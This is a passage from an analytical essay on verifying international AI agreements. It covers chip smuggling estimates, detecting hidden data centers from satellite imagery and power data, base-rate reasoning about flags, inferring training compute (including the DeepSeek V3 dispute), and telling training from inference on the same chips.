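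Epoch's published figure is a weighted blend of two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, researchers added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for unnoticed smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, and added a share for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

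Most of the uncertainty in the first route comes from not knowing what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). The guess rests partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly 25% and 33% of cases, respectively. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The true total is then 520,000 if 25% of smuggling becomes public, 1.3 million if 10% does, and about 160,000 if 80% does. These totals span nearly all of Epoch's interval for this route, although the evidence about known cases is the same in each.

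In the second route, the uncertainty comes from the number of dealers and how many chips each one sells. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that in normal periods each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these two uncertain numbers produces a long tail of very high totals.

The blended interval is narrower than either of the two it combines, and it may be too narrow. Averaging reduces uncertainty when the errors are independent, but Epoch acknowledges that both routes probably count some of the same chips. Both also rely heavily on investigative journalism. In the first route, two cases supply about 89% of the alleged total: Megaspeed, and an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The estimate would change substantially if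 either case failed in court or if a third of similar size were discovered.

Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a running total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch built its dealer model on the same work.

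Smuggled chips are also weak evidence of a covert project. Chinese buyers wanted them for ordinary business, and selling them is legal inside China. If an agreement came into force, the owners might declare them along with their other chips, so analysts should not treat all 660,000 smuggled chips as a secret reserve.

Estimates of what would remain hidden under an actual agreement are rougher still. A member of MIRI's technical governance team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unmonitored under the institute's draft, a 50-fold range, and added that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before a deal. According to a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without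 giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, accordingly describes 98.5% of existing chips as traceable. Even that small hidden share could amount to many chips. The same comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario assumes a far larger world stock than today's. How much a hidden stock of that size could achieve, and how soon, depends on how its owner uses it.

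### What satellites and power meters can find

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and must remove the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that its cooling equipment makes it recognizable from above. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small rarely has large cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility is the size of a shipping container and has no distinctive feature. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection gets much worse below that.

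The test behind this figure is small. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses out of four are still compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 50% for small sites. The result for the larger sites is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were only ten, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. They also give no false positive rate (the share of other buildings that the program would mistake for data centers), so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a positive result. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies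 may be able to find smaller sites.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report by a trained imagery analyst, is more skeptical. It doubts that analysts could find even the largest data centers from scratch, since many of the buildings are too generic, and it regards automated detection as mostly conceptual for now. The two assessments are easier to reconcile given that finding a data center in a whole country is a different task from recognizing one in a picture. Imagery works best at a known site. In Memphis, for example, aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at a data center where, according to FAS, the AI company xAI had permits for 15.

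Experienced analysts also misread what they see. Epoch's researchers once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size. At least one large company's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without showing the usual signs. Even when analysts correctly identify a data center, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to show whether it is an AI data center or another kind.

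All these results are for facilities that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, analysts could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored in one place, use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses use far less power at night, but a training cluster runs around the clock, so inspectors can look for buildings whose consumption hardly varies. Utilities have found loads of this size before. Cannabis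 growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, and each site drew about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared readings from its meters and its power lines, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Koopmanschap and Barten are much less hopeful about power monitoring, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts would blend in among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Parshall gets a better result partly by using the pattern of consumption as well as its size. More importantly, Parshall assumes inspectors can trust grid data. That is reasonable for a government policing its own companies. But a government running a covert project may also control the utility that supplies the records, so its rivals would need some way to check them.

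Parshall does provide evidence on false positives, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 500. Of 796 measured buildings that each averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six (0.75%) had consumption flat enough to deserve an inspection. The sample consisted of whatever buildings had data available. In a computer model meant to represent the whole American building stock, the share was about 0.0015%, or seven or eight buildings out of 492,000. If the measured sample is typical, about 3,700 of those 492,000 buildings would be falsely flagged. The model may leave out the unusual buildings that cause false flags, and the sample may contain too many of them.

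### What a flag is worth

When hidden data centers are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged buildings are false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could house a data center, and five of them secretly do. A screening program flags 90% of the real sites and 1% of the other buildings, which is slightly above the false positive rate in Parshall's measured sample. It would flag an average of 4.5 real sites and about 1,000 other buildings. The probability that a flagged building is a real site is therefore 4.5 divided by 1,004.5, or about 0.45%.

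A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, which makes it far stronger than most evidence in arms control. The flagged building is still almost certainly not a data center, because the prior probability was 1 in 20,000. An official who sees one satellite photograph, and hears that the program flags 90% of data centers and only 1% of other buildings, will probably conclude that the building is a data center. Analysts can guard against this error by always reporting how many buildings they screened and how many they flagged.

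A few more checks help a lot if they are independent. The table assumes that each one performs as well as the first and that analysts apply it only to buildings that every earlier check flagged.

| | Real sites remaining | Innocent buildings remaining | Chance that a remaining building is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 5 | 99,995 | 0.005% |
| After one check | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
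| After two checks | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |
| After three checks | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97% |

But the three checks also discard more than one of the five real sites, and checks are seldom independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat imagery and power data as separate channels, but a refrigerated warehouse runs day and night and has heavy cooling equipment, so it may fail both checks for the same innocent reason. If a third of the innocent buildings that fail the first check also fail the second, about 330 remain instead of 10, and each remaining building has only a 1.2% chance of being a real site.

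Concealment makes both positive and negative results weaker evidence. If it cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30%, the screening still produces 1,000 false flags but only one or two true ones, so the chance that a flagged building is a hidden data center falls to 0.15%. The chance that the screening misses all five sites rises from 0.001% to about 17%.

### Inspecting the site

A visit can settle what a building contains, as the United States found at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. American intelligence had detected a huge excavation there, and in August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that officials suspected a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Officials had reason for suspicion, since North Korea had a record of hiding plutonium work and had promised in 1994 to freeze that work. But it also had thousands of underground military installations, so a large tunnel was weak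 evidence of a nuclear site. The United States negotiated for months for access, and at one point North Korea asked for $300 million. An American team visited in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and was poorly suited to either.

The inspection cleared Kumchang-ri but provided almost no evidence about the rest of the country. In those years North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Analysts who had become less suspicious of North Korea as a whole because the tunnels were empty would have missed a real violation after the false alarm. Likewise, finding that one of 1,000 flagged buildings is clean should barely change the estimated probability that a country is hiding chips.

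Inspectors can also visit sites at random, without waiting for flags. Parshall calculated how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden cluster within two years, assuming that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If about 130 clusters of 16 chips were hidden among 235,000 possible sites, they would need about 2,650 visits a year. With 13 clusters, they would need about 24,000. American workplace safety officials carry out roughly 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage either number on its own territory. But the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three visits or seven suggests that governments would not accept nearly as many from foreign inspectors.

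A treaty body with few inspections would do better to combine chip accounts with the search for buildings. Suppose the accounts show 50,000 chips missing, which together would draw about 50 MW, and only 200 undeclared sites in the country use that much power. If analysts think there is an even chance that the chips are together at one of those sites, the prior for each site is 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 20,000. A flag from the same screening program now raises the probability to about 18%, and the program will flag only about two innocent sites, so inspectors can feasibly visit every flagged site. This works only if the shortfall is real. An innocent error like the one at Tokai would send inspectors to the wrong buildings with more confidence than before.

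New chips should be easier to control than old ones. Only a few companies make the advanced memory, packaging and lithography machines that AI chips require, so Koopmanschap and Barten believe an agreement could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. But if better algorithms let a violator manage with fewer chips, inspectors will have to find smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other controls do. Insiders may then be more useful than sensors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that a project spread over many small sites would probably need many accomplices, any of whom could talk. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and building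 staff might also notice it.

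## Inferring the size of a training run from indirect evidence

An inspector who finds 20,000 chips still has to work out what their owner did with them. Outsiders rarely see a training run, so they estimate its FLOP from a power bill, a purchase order, a research paper or the finished model. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs are usually guesses, and errors in them compound.

### Two formulas

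Analysts who know something about the hardware use

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time*.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, which for an H100 is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ in the usual 16-bit format. Utilization is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

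Analysts who know something about the model can count the operations instead:

*training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens*.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used.

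Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware formula usually requires an assumption about utilization. But a covert project wouldn't publish its parameter count or the number of tokens it trained on, so analysts checking compliance would mostly have to use the hardware formula. They would have few past cases on which to base the utilization assumption. In one analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

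Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they may be, using 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. An estimate is graded confident if the chips and the duration are known and only the utilization is assumed. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the interval runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. These grades are for estimates about companies that merely kept quiet, and a government trying to mislead outsiders could cause larger errors.

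### What each kind of evidence reveals

Power records help estimate the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch multiplies an H100's 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site that draws 27.5 megawatts would therefore hold about 20,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kilowatt per chip gives 27,500, and Parshall's 1.6 gives about 17,000. If the owner has installed newer chips that do more work per watt, all three estimates understate the site's computing capacity. A record over several months also shows when the machines were busy, which limits how long a run can have lasted.

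A developer's purchases of computing set an upper limit on the size of a training run, but usually a loose one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, though MiniMax's share would be about 12% without one family of video models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that were never released. An analyst who assumed that any of these companies had put all its research computing into one run would have overestimated the run's size several times over. However, a government in a hurry could put a larger share of its computing into one run than these companies did,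 so their shares are a poor guide to a covert project.

Published papers can supply every input, but only if the developer chooses to disclose them. If a paper describes both the hardware and the model, outsiders can run both formulas and see whether the results agree. This catches careless errors and clumsy lies, but a developer who knows the formulas can invent numbers that agree.

Analysts can make a cruder estimate from a released model's abilities. Epoch fits a curve of test scores against compute for models whose training compute is known, then uses it to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. The method works best among models of similar efficiency. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and scored well below it. A curve fitted to models like Llama would have overestimated V3's compute by more than a factor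 of two, because algorithms had improved in the meantime. Estimates from test scores therefore tend to make efficient developers appear to be violating an agreement.

### A cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose an agreement requires parties to declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Analysts know that a company owns a cluster of 20,000 H100s and think it has just finished an undeclared run. They assume 40% utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

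*20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP*.

That is six times the threshold. But the analysts have no direct evidence of utilization or duration, and they don't know whether the company used the whole cluster. The table gives the result for reasonable low and high values of each.

| | Low | Central figure | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
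| Share of the cluster used | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The range covers a factor of 13 and includes the threshold. An official who hears only "6 × 10²⁵" will think that the company exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and cannot know that the analysts' assumptions also allow for a legal run.

Giving the official only the two ends of the range would mislead in a different way, because the low end requires all three inputs to be at their lowest at once. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three inputs vary independently, the median is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the chance of a run below 10²⁵ is only about 1 in 600. The central figure of 6 × 10²⁵ is well above that median because it assumes that the company used every chip. Under the same assumptions about the ranges, the chance that the run was that large is only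 about one in ten. If the threshold had been 5 × 10²⁵, analysts who reported only the central figure would have announced a violation, even though the probability of one was about 20% given their own ranges.

The inputs are probably not independent either. A company that divides its cluster among several projects may also run each one for a shorter time and less efficiently, which makes the low end more likely than 1 in 600. A larger doubt is whether there was a training run at all. If there is a 25% chance that the cluster spent those months answering customers' questions, there is at least a 25% chance that no violation took place, however carefully the analysts estimate utilization. The width of the range matters only if the threshold falls within it. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so even a run of the smallest size in the table would violate it.

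### Training and use on the same chips

Inference, the use of a finished model, runs on the same chips as training and uses the same power and cooling systems. If the operator of a data center isn't hiding anything, the two may be easy to distinguish, since customer demand rises and falls over the day while a training run continues through the night. But an operator who wants to disguise training can schedule other work to change the pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that classifying work from power use would be difficult if a state were trying to evade detection. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then record what each known task looks like on that cluster.

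Inspectors could instead add up all the work that an operator declares and check whether it accounts for the chips' time. To do this they need to know how fast the declared work could have run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. For example, suppose the owner of the 20,000-chip cluster declares a 90-day run at 30% utilization and allows it to be monitored. If engineers actually achieved 45%, the run took only 60 days, which left the cluster free for the other 30. At 45% utilization, those 30 days would be enough for an undeclared run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

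Reinforcement learning makes the boundary less clear. A model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the work is generating text, which a model also does for customers. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for ordinary training on the chips they studied. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in an appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. At 5%, the 20,000 chips would perform less than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so the company could spend three months improving a model on the whole cluster and stay below the threshold.

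A model can also give better answers if its owner lets it compute for longer on each question. Daley points out that this extra computing can add new capabilities without another training run, and therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign only for the near term. An agreement could count reinforcement learning and inference toward its limit, but inspectors would have to measure a developer's ordinary operations as well as its occasional large runs.

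### The dispute over DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave outsiders an unusual chance to test such estimates in December 2024, when it released V3 and published the details of its training. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. Technology stocks fell around the world, and critics suggested that the company had understated its costs.

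*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., January 31, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the H800. It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million, and it called the widely quoted $6 million figure wrong.

| | DeepSeek's report | Patel and colleagues |
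|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 used to train V3 | About 50,000 available for all purposes |
| Money | $5.6 million in notional rent | $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to operate them |
| What the figures cover | The final training of one model | Training, research, serving customers and the trading of the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek |

Both sets of figures could be true, because a company with 50,000 chips can use 4% of them for one run. Patel and colleagues accepted that the $6 million covered only the chip time for the main training run. They objected to people treating it as the cost of developing the model.

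For a compliance judgment, the size of the run matters more than the company's total spending. If an analyst had treated all 50,000 chips as H100s and assumed that they worked on V3 for its 55 days at 35% utilization, the estimate would have been about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's published details imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The analyst's estimate would have been some 25 times too high, making a run below 10²⁵ FLOP look like a violation.

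Outside checks supported DeepSeek's reported costs for V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters and, by DeepSeek's account, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compared this with the reported chip-hours and found that the chips would have run at about 23% of their peak speed in the faster 8-bit format DeepSeek used. That is unremarkable for a model of this design, and the analysis found no evidence that the company had underreported its costs.

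*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the paper tested DeepSeek's token count against a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter and counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters. The rule would have predicted about a twentieth as much data if the paper had counted only the 37 billion active parameters.

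Neither check could establish how many tokens DeepSeek used. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because the company published the model, but they had to trust its token count. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens, the run would have been twice as large and the implied utilization would have been 46%, which is high but not absurd. With five times as many, utilization would have exceeded 100%, so the company would have had to hide chips as well. The checks therefore make a large lie about tokens alone implausible, but they don't rule out a modest one.

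### What later evidence added

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* traced the number to SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published *DeepSeek Debates*. It consisted of the same 50,000 Hopper chips plus 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek could use, but the committee presented the number as the chips used to develop DeepSeek's models. An analyst who treated the committee's statement as independent evidence would have counted the same estimate twice and mistaken access to chips for use of them.

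In September 2025, a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s and cost $294,000. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* left out the cost of V3, which was 19 times as much. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the paper, for the first time, that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments.

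If these figures are right, both outside estimates of R1 were too high. Because the original paper did not mention compute, Patel and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. But the run DeepSeek later described needed only a quarter of the cluster it had already disclosed for V3. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, 3.4 times the reported cost. It assumed that 65,536 answers were generated at each step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this guess was its largest source of uncertainty. The revised paper gives 512 for a smaller experimental model. If R1 used 512 as well, Epoch overestimated the computation in the main phase by a factor of about 128. Its dollar estimate was much closer only because the chips would have run at 1% or 2% of peak speed, far below what Epoch had assumed. A roughly correct cost estimate is therefore weak evidence that the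 FLOP estimate behind it is correct, and compute thresholds are set in FLOP.

Other evidence seemed to confirm the V3 figures but added little. Nvidia records obtained by the House committee repeat the 2.788 million chip-hours, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The wording closely follows DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. They would probably have written the same sentence whether the number was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

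In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided physical evidence that did not depend on anyone's statements. Developers start a model from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves faint traces in the finished parameters. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It traced V3 to Hopper chips, but it can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't resolve a separate dispute over which of the two DeepSeek used. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after export controls began, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s.

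Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of V3's cluster at 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. The calculation uses the model's size and its training data, so it has the same weakness as the earlier checks. For V4-Pro, a DeepSeek model from April 2026, the traces match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need an American license for export to China. The best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. DeepSeek could have acquired restricted chips after 2024, so this is not evidence that it lied about V3.

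V3's training probably took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an error of more than a factor of 3 would be surprising. Such good accuracy depended on DeepSeek publishing the model and describing how it was trained. Accusations that DeepSeek copied other firms' models do not change the estimate, although copying could explain how V3 became so capable with so little compute.

### How seismologists corrected their estimates of Soviet tests

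American analysts once had a similar problem with nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons. American seismologists could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they inferred the yield of each test from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula of the form

*magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)*.

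They knew the yields of American tests in Nevada, so they could work out *a* and *b* for that site. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of a wave's energy than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registers roughly 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than an equal one in Nevada. With *b* at about 0.8, a difference of 0.4 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of more than 450.

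The US government corrected for the geology, but for years its correction was too small. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1986 the CIA revised its method, which lowered its estimates. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

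Later that year, in a joint experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The visitors placed sensing cables in the ground near the explosion, so they could measure its yield without relying on how distant rock carries seismic waves. By comparing this yield with the seismic signal, they could check the constant for Kazakhstan directly. The treaty finally entered into force in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed such on-site measurements.

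The wrong constant shifted every estimate in the same direction, as the powder at Tokai did, so more seismic data from Soviet tests could not have removed the bias on its own. Estimates of training compute can contain the same kind of error. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for H800s than Epoch's usual range because the chips exchange data more slowly. An analyst who applied the middle of Epoch's range, 40%, to a Chinese cluster that achieved 25% would overestimate the compute used in each run by a factor of 1.6.

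The joint tests that Daley proposes could include an equivalent of the 1988 experiment. One party would run an agreed training job of known size at a declared facility, and the other would estimate its size from power use and time. Utilization would soon change, unlike the rock under Kazakhstan, so the parties would have to repeat the test. A host that planned to cheat could also run the job inefficiently on purpose, which would lead the visitors to underestimate the size of its later training runs.

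## Telling forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines

An analyst who knows the exact size of a training run may still not know whether the work was allowed. The same chips can train a banned model or a permitted one, run a model that answers customers' questions, or simulate the weather, and these jobs often look alike from outside. Suppose a data center runs at full power every night for a month. If that is equally likely under forbidden and permitted work, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the analyst's probability that the work is forbidden should not change.

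Analysts find it hard to disregard evidence that fits their suspicion, even when it fits innocent activity equally well. An analyst watching a site might receive one report a month, of a chip delivery, a round of hiring, a new fence or heavy power use. Each is consistent with a covert project but just as common at an honest company, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the analyst's estimate. If the analyst starts at a 5% probability of a violation and treats each report as slight support, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the first report raises the probability only to 6.4%, which seems cautious. But the probability reaches 20% after six months, 55% after a year and 97% after two years.

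An analyst can catch the error by putting a site known to be honest through the same process. If that site also ends at 97%, the number reflects only how long the analyst has been watching.

### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, sort dual-use technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, that access shows them more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

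| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material | Biotechnology; satellites since the 1970s |

A technology's place in this table can change. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and nuclear missiles, so the United States asked for on-site inspections as part of a missile freeze. Moscow refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known pads. The two governments could then limit missiles without inspections. Satellites became harder to tell from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

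Daley places large training clusters between missiles in silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of chips is big and fixed in place, so outsiders have a fair chance of recognizing it, which helps them count capacity. But just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, a cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Outsiders have much less chance of telling these uses apart, and the operator can switch between them by loading different software. For judging use, then, data centers belong with biotechnology in the worst corner of the table, where Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to end up. AI research is harder still to judge, because it may need only a few chips and because the same methods can improve a medical model and a weapon.

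Earlier inspectors often had a simpler job. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned missile. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, mentions that case and notes that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required.

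The parties can make forbidden work easier to tell from permitted work by changing the machines. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, chips joined by slow cables can run a finished model but cannot efficiently train a large one, because chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may defeat this approach, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into distributed training.

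### Signals that separate training from inference

Sufficiently fine-grained power measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing, which a monthly power bill cannot. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

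Gargiulo and Kulp then tested their method against four ways of disguising training as inference. A toughened version of the detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four, even without earlier examples of the disguise being tested. It did worse against the fourth, which matters because a cheater needs only one disguise that works.

Suppose the detector correctly flags 97% of training and wrongly flags 3% of inference. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 32. If inspectors took one reading from each chip at a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, they would get about 300 false flags. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were independent, but the detector might wrongly flag an unusual, innocent program every time.

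Gargiulo and Kulp's method also requires a probe at the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter for a whole data center and tests its detector on simulated power data. It also discusses other loads that resemble training and would cause false alarms. Real training can produce a strong signal at this scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, thousands of chips paused and resumed together, and the site's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at once.

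However, signs of training don't show a violation by themselves, because both reference agreements allow some training. A five-second recording from one chip can't show whether the run will stop at 10²³ FLOP or continue to 10²⁵. If the owner has declared a permitted run, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 for training has a ratio of about 1 for a violation. The detector is most useful at a site whose owner has declared only inference, since any training there would contradict the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of this situation, in which episodes of training were hidden inside declared service to customers.

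### Forbidden research

The parties may disagree about what a limit on research forbids, and better sensors can't resolve that disagreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict new ways to train general-purpose AI that "significantly increase model capabilities" or dramatically reduce the compute required. They would also restrict methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. A central office would decide which restricted research is banned and which is only monitored, and it could move the boundary later.

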